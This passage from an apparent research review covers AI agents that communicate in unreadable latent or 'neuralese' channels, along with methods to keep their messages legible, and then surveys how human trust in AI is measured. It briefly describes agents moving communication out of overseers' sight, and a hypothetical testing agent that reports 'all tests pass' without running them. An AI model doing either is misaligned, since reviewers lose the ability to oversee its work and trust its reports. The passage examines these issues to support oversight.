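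Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a system, LatentMAS, from existing models without further training. In one version, four agents work in a chain as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question and calculates a hidden state, but instead of turning this into a word, it feeds the state back into itself as the next input. Hidden states and ordinary inputs have different statistical patterns, so the system first converts each state *h* into a suitable input *e*:

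e = hWₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W⁺ₒᵤₜWᵢₙ

Wᵢₙ is the table that turns tokens into inputs, and W⁺ₒᵤₜ approximately reverses the step that turns hidden states into scores for possible tokens. The planner repeats the process for up to 80 steps. It then passes its key-value cache, the intermediate results that serve as the model's working memory, to the critic, which places this cache before its own and continues from there. Only the solver writes text, so the log contains the question and the answer but no discussion in between.

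The benefits are large. One of the tests was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A chain of agents running on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, produced these results:

| | Accuracy | Tokens generated | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 39.9% | 6,435 | 813 seconds |
| Team communicating in text | 43.4% | 17,986 | 5,771 seconds |
| Team communicating latently | 45.5% | 4,571 | 854 seconds |

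Across nine benchmarks, latent teams were on average 4 to 4.3 times as fast as text-based teams and used 70.8 to 83.7 percent fewer tokens, depending on how the researchers organised the team. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, repeats these figures and adds that the agents were up to 14.6 percent more accurate, but that gain is over a single model working alone. Compared with text-based teams, Zou and colleagues report average accuracy gains of only 2.8 and 4.6 percent, and latent teams did slightly worse on some tests. So the main reason to give up readable messages is to save time and computing costs, and improved accuracy is a smaller reason.

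It is unclear how many deployed agents communicate this way. In December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents were talking to each other in a language of their own. Scribner notes that researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments, but that Smith did not say which agents use it or how widespread it is.

### Teaching agents to write for people

If task reward doesn't favour human language, developers can add training that does, which researchers call grounding. Lazaridou and colleagues' image labelling was an early form, and later work extended it from single words to descriptions. Language-grounded learning, from 2024, trains agents to send messages close to the numerical representations of sentences a language model would write in the same situation. Language-augmented learning, from 2025, trains agents both to act and to describe their observations in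 human-defined language.

Grounding requires somebody to supply examples of the right words for each situation, and agents will find it hard to express anything the examples leave out. If the refund team's examples describe payments and receipts but never mention rounding, the agents have no grounded way to report a rounding error and may invent their own wording.

Training for legibility rewards the agent directly when a reader understands it. In its simplest form, the total reward is

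R = R_task + λR_reader

where R_reader is high if a reader recovers the message's meaning, and λ sets how much this counts compared with success at the task. With λ at zero, the agents are back in the referential game. With a high λ, they may spend effort on explanation that the task doesn't need, and accept a worse result if it is easier to describe.

People are slow and expensive readers, so developers would prefer to use another model. But GlossoGen's weaker models learned unreadable languages just by seeing them in use. A model that serves as the reader throughout training might do the same, and R_reader would then rise while people understood less. Replacing the reader regularly, or keeping it fixed as Facebook's researchers did with one of their bots, would guard against this. Neither would make the messages faithful, because a testing agent that writes "all tests pass" without running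 the tests would still earn the full reward for being understood.

### Prototype tokens and message budgets

Another approach lets agents keep their own code but gives it a form that people can learn. Limiting agents to a finite set of symbols helps, because people can list the symbols and work out when agents use each one. In OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, agents exchanged continuous values during training, which made learning fast. The values gradually converged on discrete symbols that were easier to interpret.

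Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) went further and tested a code of this kind with people in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*. They trained agents on two kinds of game. In one, agents search a grid for another agent. In the other, up to ten cars cross a traffic junction but cannot see each other, so they have to communicate to avoid collisions.

At each step, an agent turns its internal state into one of a limited number of prototypes, which are tokens with positions in a mathematical space. The usual alternative, a one-hot token, is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token it is. Any two one-hot tokens are equally far apart, so the distance between them conveys nothing. The distance between prototypes varies, so it can reflect how similar their meanings are. On a 9 × 9 grid, the agents used nine prototypes, each for a distinct patch, and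 prototypes that were close together tended to refer to nearby patches (r² ≈ 0.5, compared with 0 for one-hot tokens). Someone who has learned what one prototype means can therefore make a reasonable guess about nearby ones.

Karten and colleagues also limited how often agents could send messages. Let *b* be the budget, as a share of the maximum possible communication, and *c* the share that the agents actually use. The training reward includes a term based on the distance between the two:

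- (b − c) / b, if c is at or below b
- (b − c) / (1 − b), if c is above b

The term is zero when agents use exactly their budget and −1 when they send a message at every step. With a budget of 30 percent, agents that communicate 65 percent of the time score −0.5. Two more terms, for the latest change and the running total, help prevent bursts of messages. The agents first learned to play with communication always switched on, because training was unstable when they had to learn how to act and when to stay silent at the same time.

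These restrictions lowered the agents' success rate. At the medium-difficulty junction, agents that could send any list of numbers at every step succeeded in 99.7 percent of runs. Prototypes reduced this to 95.9 percent, and a 30 percent budget reduced it further to 93.1 percent. Failures therefore rose from 3 to 69 per 1,000 runs, a loss that Karten and colleagues describe as minimal. That increase may not matter in a game, but it would matter for real traffic or refunds.

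The code also didn't show what a car would do next, because agents at the junction sent the same prototype whether they were about to accelerate or brake. A prototype gave only a rough position, and the same one could refer to several positions. Agents mostly announced themselves on entering the junction and sent less information later, so receivers had to remember the earlier messages.

#### Can people learn the code?

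Karten and colleagues paired each participant with an agent in a search game to find out whether people could use prototypes. In the game, a parent has up to 20 steps to find a lost child on a grid, and the child can send one token to indicate where it is. The researchers recruited 106 people online and excluded 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. Half of the participants used prototypes and half used one-hot tokens. Everyone played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, without being told what the tokens meant. Both groups saw the tokens in the same layout, but the researchers shuffled the one-hot tokens so that a token's position did not indicate its meaning.

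Teams with prototypes needed 12.74 steps on average, about 7 percent fewer than the 13.64 needed by teams with one-hot tokens. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but it came from the rounds in which the person played the child and sent the message. In those rounds, teams needed 13.09 steps with prototypes and 14.54 with one-hot tokens. When the person played the parent and had to interpret the agent's token, prototypes did not help significantly. Karten and colleagues suggest that human parents keep exploring after a misleading token, while agent parents rely on it more.

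People also chose tokens faster over the rounds, especially with prototypes (r = −0.24 between round number and reaction time, compared with −0.08). The number of steps did not clearly fall with practice. The experiment therefore supports the view that people can learn to *write* in a well-organised agent code. There is much weaker evidence that they can learn to *read* one, which is mostly what the refund team's reviewer has to do.

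#### How often should agents send messages?

For the experiment on message frequency, the researchers recruited 142 people and removed 16 who did not complete it. Each participant drove one car through the junction among five to nine agents, choosing at each step whether to go or brake. The software translated prototypes into warning triangles that showed participants where other cars might be. One group received messages at every step, while the agents in the other two groups had message budgets of 50 and 30 percent. Each person played 20 rounds.

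| | Every step | 50% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone: success | 95.9% | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| With a human driver: success | 74.6% | 80.1% | 79.1% |
| Human driver: average progress | 11.23 | 11.74 | 11.57 |
| Human driver: reaction time | 1.12 s | 0.98 s | 1.16 s |

Agents did slightly worse with fewer messages, but people did better. People's reaction time, which Karten and colleagues treat as a sign of mental workload, fell only with the 50 percent budget. The researchers suggest that constant messages overload people, while very rare ones are hard to remember. The difference in success was significant (p = 0.026), but the test treated 2,408 rounds as independent. Each person played about 20 rounds, and rounds by the same driver are probably alike, so the result is less certain than it looks.

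Both experiments measured performance and workload. Participants were not asked whether they trusted the agents, or tested on whether they could tell a good message from a bad one. Someone who acts on a message may trust it, or may have no other information to act on.

Budgets can also make messages in English harder to read. Karten and colleagues limited how often agents send messages, and the software translated each one for the driver. A company that limits the number of words instead creates the same pressure to be brief that produced "@D8fB". A safer budget for the refund team would limit how many reports reach the reviewer but let the testing agent write each one in full sentences.

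### Translating what agents send

Developers can also leave the agents' communication as it is and translate it for people. In 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a method for translating neuralese. According to Karten and colleagues, the method interprets a message by its effect on a human listener. If "@D8fB" makes the receiving agent do what a person would do on hearing "cool the left side", that phrase is a good translation.

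*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* applies machine translation to agents' codes without any examples of matching sentences. Translation worked better when the agents' task involved varied meanings. Complex tasks with a narrow range of meanings produced codes that were harder to interpret but still translatable. Nobody has a correct translation to compare the result with, and a fluent English sentence can still be wrong. A reader who can't understand the original has to check the translation against what the agents do next.

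GlossoGen found that weaker models can learn an existing language, so a model that people know well might be able to learn the agents' language by observing it and act as an interpreter. Its account would still be an AI system's report about other AI systems, and would raise the same questions about faithfulness.

Latent messages are harder to make readable because they can contain so much. Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" to LatentMAS that converts an agent's internal states into text. But by their theoretical estimate, which assumes that models represent concepts in a particular linear way, one latent step on the 8-billion-parameter model can hold as much as roughly 377 tokens of text. A complete written version of 40 steps could run to about 15,000 tokens, and producing it would lose much of the time that latent communication saves. A shorter translation would be easier to read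 but would leave things out.

### Banning unreadable channels

A company can forbid unreadable communication. Microsoft AI's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, according to Scribner. Baronchelli quotes the code's rationale: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." In a related report, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, Microsoft argues that developers should give advanced agents more autonomy in research only if people can monitor them.

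Such a rule has a clear advantage over translation because it keeps the original messages in a form people can inspect, but it gives up the efficiency of latent communication. Zou and colleagues found that, on average, text-based teams generate 3.4 to 6.1 times as many tokens as latent ones and take at least four times as long. A company that follows the rule while its competitors don't would have to accept slower or more expensive agents.

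The rule is easiest to apply to latent channels, because developers decide whether to build them. Shorthand is harder because it is a matter of degree. The reviewer might accept "RF3" for a refund test if the log defines it, but not a page of undefined abbreviations, and a company would have to decide how much to allow. It could ask people outside the team to explain a sample of messages and compare their answers with what the agents did. This takes staff time, but it would also catch plain English used with private meanings, which, as Baronchelli points out, the word "neuralese" doesn't usually cover.

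## How do researchers ask people whether they trust an AI?

The refund team's log shows which pieces of code the reviewer accepted, but not whether she trusted the agent that wrote them. Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask her. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Researchers can also ask a single question repeatedly, interview people, or have them rank several agents.

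### Four ways to ask

The quickest method is to ask people to rate one statement, such as "I trust the agent", as in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. This takes seconds, so researchers can ask a code reviewer again after every piece of code and track how her trust falls after a mistake and recovers. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, think one question may be enough if it names the task, as in "Do you trust X to do Y?" If the question doesn't name a task, her rating may drop from one day to the next only because she has a different task in mind. One rating also can't show whether she doubts the agent's skill or its honesty, and a single misclick changes the whole score.

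A multi-item scale asks people to rate several statements and averages the ratings, so that careless answers partly cancel out. Scores on groups of statements can also show what a person doubts about the AI. But answering twelve questions interrupts the work, so researchers usually ask them only at the end of a task and miss any changes in trust along the way. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) complain that newcomers to the field tend to write their own questions without testing them, which makes results hard to compare.

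In a ranking, a reviewer puts the planning, coding and testing agents in order of trust, or picks the one she would rather work with. This avoids the noise that arises when people use a rating scale differently, such as when one reviewer's 5 out of 7 means the same as a colleague's 6. But a ranking doesn't show how much she trusts any of the agents, and she may distrust even the one she ranks first. Comparing every pair of *n* agents takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 3 for three agents but 66 for twelve.

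Researchers can also rank partners by their average trust ratings, but the ranking may depend on the question. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2023 paper, participants worked with a partner introduced as an AI, a robot or a human. On a trust rating during the task, the human averaged 3.66 and the robot 3.30. On a longer questionnaire, the robot scored higher, at 3.87 against 3.31. Only 33 or 34 people rated each partner and their answers varied a lot, so neither difference is firm evidence that people trusted one partner more.

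Interviews and open-ended questions let people give answers that researchers didn't anticipate. The reviewer might explain that she trusts the coding agent with everything except rounding, a distinction missing from ready-made scales. In a think-aloud study, she would say what she was thinking while deciding whether to check a piece. However, interviews take a long time, and the answers are hard to turn into comparable scores. People may also give reasons that sound sensible but had little to do with their decision.

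### What makes a questionnaire sound?

*Trust in automated vehicles* lists reliability and validity among the main criteria for a questionnaire. A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid. For example, if people rate an agent as "polite", "friendly" and "pleasant", their answers will probably agree closely, but the average measures the agent's charm rather than people's trust in it.

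The usual test of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how closely the answers to different items agree. If *k* items vary equally and have an average correlation of *r* with each other, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the items in a scale have an average correlation of 0.5 with each other, alpha is 0.75 for three items and 0.92 for twelve. Longer scales therefore look more reliable even if their items are no better. A very high alpha may also mean that several items are rewordings of the same question.

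Factor structure describes which items rise and fall together. Suppose four reviewers rate the coding agent from 1 to 7 on four words, two of them negative. To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the ratings on the negative words by subtracting them from 8, then average all four.

| Reviewer | Reliable | Dependable | Deceptive | Suspicious | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who has seen only good work | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6.25 |
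| Ben, who has just joined | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Carla, who has seen good code and false reports | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Dev, who has seen only bad work | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2.25 |

The first two words always get the same rating, and ratings of the last two rise and fall together, but a reviewer's answer to "reliable" doesn't help predict their answer to "deceptive". These ratings have two factors. A single score hides this, and gives Ben, who knows almost nothing, the same result as Carla, who has good reasons both to use the agent and to check its reports. If the company employed only people like Ana and Dev, one factor would be enough to describe their answers.

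To test whether a questionnaire measures trust, researchers check whether its scores fall when a system behaves worse. They also check whether the scores correlate with related attitudes but not unrelated ones, and whether they predict what people do.

### The main scales

One of the earliest scales for trust in machines is based on research on couples. In 1985, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna published a questionnaire about trust in a romantic partner. According to the University of Salford's *Trust Scale*, its 17 items, scored from −3 to 3, cover predictability, dependability and faith. In 1996, Muir and Moray adapted these ideas for people who supervised a simulated industrial process, and added competence, responsibility and reliability. Applied to the testing agent, predictability would mean the reviewer can foresee what it will do, and dependability that she can count on it. Faith would mean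 she expects it to cope with situations she has never seen. Rempel and colleagues thought trust develops through these three stages, so a new user may not yet be able to answer the questions about faith.

#### The Trust in Automation Scale

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, objected that earlier questionnaires reflected the theories of the people who wrote them, so they built their own from words that people associate with trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether 138 words had to do with trust and wrote descriptions of trust that supplied 38 more. Then 120 people rated how closely 96 of the words related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of every pair in a set of 30 words, 435 pairs in all. The researchers sorted the words into clusters and turned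 these into 12 statements.

A journal version by Jian, Bisantz and Drury followed in 2000, and the scale has become the most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI. Its other names include the Trust between People and Automation scale. People rate each of its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". In the original scoring, researchers reverse the ratings for the first five and average all 12.

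Nobody rated an actual machine during this process. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website that assesses questionnaires for human-robot interaction, say the scale meets 6 of 13 guidelines. They note that participants judged single words and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements.

One of the seven trust statements is "I am familiar with the system". Some of the seven students had rated familiarity as unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept it because earlier questionnaires had included it. If a reviewer gets to know a bad agent well, her familiarity rating may rise from 1 to 7, which adds 0.86 points to her average across the seven trust statements even if she trusts the agent no more.

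#### The Trust Scale for Explainable AI

Hoffman and colleagues developed a shorter scale for research on AI systems that explain themselves. It has eight items, one of them negative, and draws on older scales, including Jian and colleagues'. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) note that the scale's creators offered no evidence of its validity, and report that it performed well in their own test with 1,485 people. The scale measures trust in a system, so researchers who use it still need a separate test of whether people understood an explanation.

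#### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

Malle and Ullman wanted a questionnaire that distinguishes trust in an agent's competence from trust in its moral qualities. They first asked people to place 62 words on a line between the two, and were surprised to find four groups of words instead of two. Their first version therefore has 16 items in four subscales (Ullman and Malle, 2019, *MDMT*). People rate how well each word fits the agent from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very").

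In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 words into between two and six groups and then named the groups themselves. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74 percent of them made four or more. Their names matched the four existing subscales and a fifth, benevolence, so version 2 has 20 items. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists them:

| | Subscale | Items |
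|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

A person can also answer "Does Not Fit", which counts as a missing value. If the reviewer rates the coding agent 6 for "reliable", 5 for "predictable" and 6 for "dependable" but answers "Does Not Fit" for "consistent", her score for the subscale is the mean of the other three ratings, about 5.7.

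People may not use all five distinctions when they judge a particular agent. Malle and Ullman report that the subscales often correlate above 0.5 and that analyses usually find only two factors. But when Ullman told participants about an agent's kindness, their benevolence ratings changed more than their other ratings did. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell significantly after a robot violated people's trust, while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). With only 14 usable participants, that study can't show that performance trust stayed the same. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database credited version 2 with meeting only 3 of 13 guidelines, partly because much of the evidence is in Ullman's dissertation and not in the paper they assessed.

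#### Tool or teammate?

Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance subscales may be enough for a machine such as a self-driving car, while a social robot that talks may also require the moral ones. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 45 questionnaire studies. They distinguish cognitive trust, a judgement of reliability and competence, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. They propose choosing a measure according to how human-like the system is and what people use it for.

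The reviewer uses the coding agent mostly as a tool. If she can test the code, she never has to rely on the agent's claims about it, so questions about performance cover most of what she needs to decide. The Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust Scale for Explainable AI also suit a tool better, because neither has separate scores for competence and candour. The testing agent is closer to a teammate, because its product is a report. She may consider it highly skilled and still suspect that it leaves out skipped tests. Of the subscales here, "transparent" comes closest to measuring whether she thinks its messages are faithful.

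The "Does Not Fit" option is useful for both agents, since many people will find it absurd to call software kind. But it can also distort a comparison. If 30 of 40 reviewers choose it for "sincere", the average comes only from the 10 who believe software can be sincere, and they may also be the most inclined to trust it.

### Tests of the Trust in Automation Scale

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025) tested the Trust in Automation Scale in two studies with 270 Americans each. Every participant read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps choose a mobile phone plan. In the description, the application performed well or badly in the first study, and acted with high or low integrity in the second.

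The scores fell sharply when the application was worse, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations for performance and 1.5 to 2.5 for integrity. People who generally trust machines tended to give higher scores, although in the first study this was consistent only when the application performed well. A general tendency to trust other people mostly made no difference, so a questionnaire on how trusting someone is may be a poor predictor of how they will treat an AI agent.

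McGrath and colleagues also asked whether participants would follow the system's recommendation. A model that included the trust score explained over 70 percent of the variation in these intentions. People who have just reported that they are confident in a system are likely to say they would follow it, so the high figure is not very surprising. The researchers call for studies of actual behaviour.

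The researchers then looked for a shorter version suitable for repeated use. The three items that did best measure how confident a person feels in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how able they are to trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, this short form also detected poor performance and low integrity, although none of its items mentions integrity. It predicted people's intentions about as well as the full scale.

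The three-item short form had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97. That requires an average correlation of about 0.92 between items, so participants gave almost the same answer three times. The short form therefore measures much the same thing as the single statement "I trust the agent", slightly more reliably. It works well for tracking trust over a long task, but it can't show what caused a change.

### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

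Researchers who average all 12 items assume that distrust is simply low trust. Jian and colleagues had evidence for this, since the words people rated as close to trust, such as "honesty", were those they rated as far from distrust (correlations of −0.95 to −0.96).

However, these correlations are between words, not people's attitudes, so they show that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings in English. "Rich" and "indebted" might also look like opposites in such a test, but a person can be both, for example by owning a large house with a large mortgage.

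Scharowski and colleagues draw on a different tradition, which includes the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes. In this view, trust goes with calm and positive feelings, and distrust with fear and scepticism. One person can have both. For example, someone may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust the scientific references it supplies. Low trust combined with low distrust would mean that a person doesn't yet know enough to judge, like Ben in the example above. The distinction matters in practice because Ben needs information about the agent, while Carla needs the agent to stop sending false reports.

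Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the Trust in Automation Scale.

A single-factor model fitted their answers poorly. It scored 0.887 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A model with separate trust and distrust factors scored 0.952, but its error measure (RMSEA) was 0.103, above the common limit of 0.06. In the 2024 version of the analysis, the researchers called the scale's quality "somewhat acceptable", and only after removing some items. In 2025 they endorsed all 12 items, provided that researchers average the trust and distrust items separately.

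The average scores support separate attitudes less clearly:

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seems to ignore a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Trust was 2.57 points lower and distrust 2.50 points higher for the bad chatbot than for the good one. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. On average, trust and distrust moved in opposite directions by almost the same amount. The videos showed systems that were simply good or bad, so they gave people little reason to feel trust and distrust at once. An agent that writes excellent code but misreports its test results would better show whether people can feel both.

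The second factor may also come from the wording. All five distrust items are negative and all seven trust items are positive, and some people answer negative statements differently whatever they are about. Researchers have found artificial factors of this kind in software usability questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that theory supports separating trust from distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors and could not rule out the same explanation, but they continued to use a single score because all the items agreed closely. An experiment could help settle the matter by adding negative trust items, such as "The system is not reliable", and positive distrust items, such as "I have no need to be on my guard". If the items still grouped by wording, the second factor would be an artefact.

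Reporting two scores is safer for now, because readers can calculate a single score from them but can't work out Ben's or Carla's original scores from a single 4.25.

### Trust in one piece of advice

The scales described so far measure trust in a system as a whole, but the reviewer has to decide about one piece of code at a time. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire for a similar situation, in which a person has just received medical advice from an AI.

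They object that most scales ask about a system's qualities, such as whether it is reliable. Such questions measure perceived trustworthiness, not a person's own attitude towards following the system. Some researchers measure perceived trustworthiness on purpose. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues tested eight items on qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy with 752 British users of language models. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes another mixture, in which a single questionnaire covers both an attitude and an intention to act.

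Kopka and colleagues had a language model write 60 candidate items, and software discarded those that were too similar or did not group consistently. Ten experts then judged the remaining 28, and the researchers kept ten, five for trust and five for distrust. Both sets cover thoughts and feelings. One trust item is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and one distrust item is "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". A four-item version is available for studies with little time.

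The researchers tested the scale with 385 people in Britain. Each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They then saw an AI's advice, chose again and filled in the questionnaire. The five trust items correlated at 0.75 on average and had an alpha of 0.94, as the formula above predicts. Treating trust and distrust as two factors fitted the answers better than treating them as one, but the factors correlated at −0.84, so people who trusted the advice rarely distrusted it as well.

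For 146 participants, the advice contradicted their first choice, and the researchers could see whether they switched. Switching had these correlations with the questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Correlation with following the advice |
|---|---|
| New scale, trust items | 0.35 |
| New scale, distrust items | −0.19 |
| Trust in Automation Scale | 0.24 |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.07 |

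Kopka and colleagues conclude that questions about the specific situation explain behaviour better than general ones. That is plausible, but the margins of error for the two correlations, 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) and 0.24 (0.09 to 0.39), overlap widely. Even at the higher correlation, trust accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in who switched (0.35² ≈ 0.12). Participants also answered the questionnaire after making their second choice, so some may have reported trust to match what they had just done. The correlation doesn't show whether trust was appropriate, because people who followed good advice and people who followed bad advice would both count as relying on the AI.

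A version for the refund team could ask the reviewer how comfortable she is accepting a particular piece of code. Researchers would have to compare her answers for sound and flawed code to find out whether a message such as "tests skipped" improved her judgement.

### What distorts the answers?

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original Trust in Automation Scale is skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that people trust an agent. Comparisons between two agents are more reliable, as long as the bias affects both equally.

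Positively worded items also cause problems if some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose a reviewer in a hurry answers 5 to everything. Her score is 5 on the three-item short form, which has only positive statements. On the full scale, where reversing the distrust items turns each 5 into a 3, her score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3)/12, or about 4.2. The negative items correct part of the error, and a researcher who sees the same answer to "deceptive" and "reliable" can suspect that she wasn't paying attention. But careless answers also make trust and distrust look less like opposites than they are.

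The order of the items may also affect people's answers. People who fill in the Trust in Automation Scale in its original order rate whether the system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful before they rate any of its strengths. This could make them wary, or make them feel that the accusations go too far. Ullman and Malle recommend mixing the items in blocks of four, with one from each subscale. If a study uses several questionnaires, an earlier one can also influence answers to the next. Scharowski and colleagues therefore presented the trust scale first and randomised the order of the rest.

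#### Rating an agent one barely knows

People will rate their trust in an agent even if they have hardly used it. Kohn and colleagues explain that early ratings depend more on a person's general readiness to trust, and that this influence fades with experience. They recommend measuring trust before and after people work with a system. In one study reviewed by Aquilino and colleagues, participants who received no information about an AI's performance, and so could not have based their ratings on it, reported more trust than those who did.

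A weakness of much of the validation research is that participants don't interact with the system they rate. McGrath and colleagues gave participants descriptions to read, and Scharowski and colleagues used videos. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) makes this criticism of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, whose creators validated it with sentences about a robot's behaviour, and warns that it may not work reliably in real interactions. A reader of a two-paragraph story has no deadline and nothing to lose, so they aren't vulnerable in the way Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

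#### Does asking about trust change behaviour?

Filling in a questionnaire could change what people do next, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. If the reviewer has just rated how deceptive the testing agent is, she may check its next report more carefully. Researchers who ask after every piece of code would then be measuring a reviewer who is more suspicious than she normally is at work.

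*Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the timing and length of a trust questionnaire affect how people work with an AI. In the study, 149 people judged patterns in geometric figures with an AI's help. They completed either a longer or a shorter questionnaire, either before the first block of tasks or before the second. Neither the timing nor the length made a detectable difference to how often they agreed with the AI's recommendations or how long they took.

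This is reassuring for studies that ask about trust once or twice, but the sample was modest. Comparing two halves of 149 people will usually detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, but can easily miss a smaller one. The experiment also didn't test reviewers who answer the same question fifty times in a day.

Schrills and colleagues found that trust ratings correlated only weakly with how much people depended on the AI. Participants' dependence instead matched the level of reliability the researchers had told them to expect.

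## How is trust measured from behaviour?

Trust ratings can differ from what people do, so a researcher who wants to know how far the refund team's reviewer relies on the agents has to observe her work. The company's log already holds much of the evidence, including which pieces of code she accepted, which she opened first and when she overruled the testing agent. These records show reliance, but they are evidence of trust only if the researcher can rule out other reasons for what she did. To judge whether her reliance was justified, someone has to know which pieces of code were sound.

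### What researchers count

Many experiments use what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge-advisor framework, a set-up from research on human advice. A "judge" answers a question, receives an "advisor's" answer and then answers again. Suppose the reviewer skims 100 pieces of code and marks each as sound or flawed. She then reads the testing agent's verdicts, which contradict hers on 30 pieces, and changes her mind on 14 of those. The first two rows of the table use these numbers.

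| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | outputs accepted / all outputs | 84 / 100 = 84% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 14 / 30 = 47% |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5 |
| Delegation rate | tasks handed over / tasks she could hand over | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Checking rate | outputs inspected / all outputs | 25 / 100 = 25% |
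| Trust-game investment | money sent / money received | $6 / $10 = 60% |

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect. Researchers often call it the agreement fraction if the output is a verdict or a recommendation. It exaggerates the agent's influence, because 70 of the 84 verdicts the reviewer accepts match what she already thought. The switch fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, leaves out those 70.

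For an agent that raises alarms, a single rate can also hide differences in how people respond to its warnings and its all-clears. The reviewer might act on every warning from the testing agent but doubt its reports of no faults. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that missed faults tend to make people doubt an all-clear, whereas false alarms make them slow to respond to warnings.

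A switch isn't always a response to the advice, since people who are unsure may change their answer anyway. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often people switched on two-option questions with a chance rate of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is a person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. By this formula, someone with no confidence would switch half the time by chance, and someone who is certain would never switch.

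Weight of advice suits numerical answers. It measures how far a person moves from her own estimate towards the advice. If the reviewer estimates that a job will take 40 hours, the planning agent advises 60 and she settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The measure is unreliable when the two initial estimates are close together. If the agent had advised 41 and she had moved to 43 for reasons of her own, the weight would be 3.

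Plans and reports have no such scale. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) instead compares an AI's advice with the plan a person submitted, using cosine similarity, a number from 0 to 1 for how alike two texts are. When participants had asked for advice, 53 percent of their plans scored above 0.8, compared with 5 percent when they had declined it. This method detects copying well, but it can miss a correction. If the reviewer deletes the word "not" from an agent's plan, she has overruled it, but the two texts remain almost identical.

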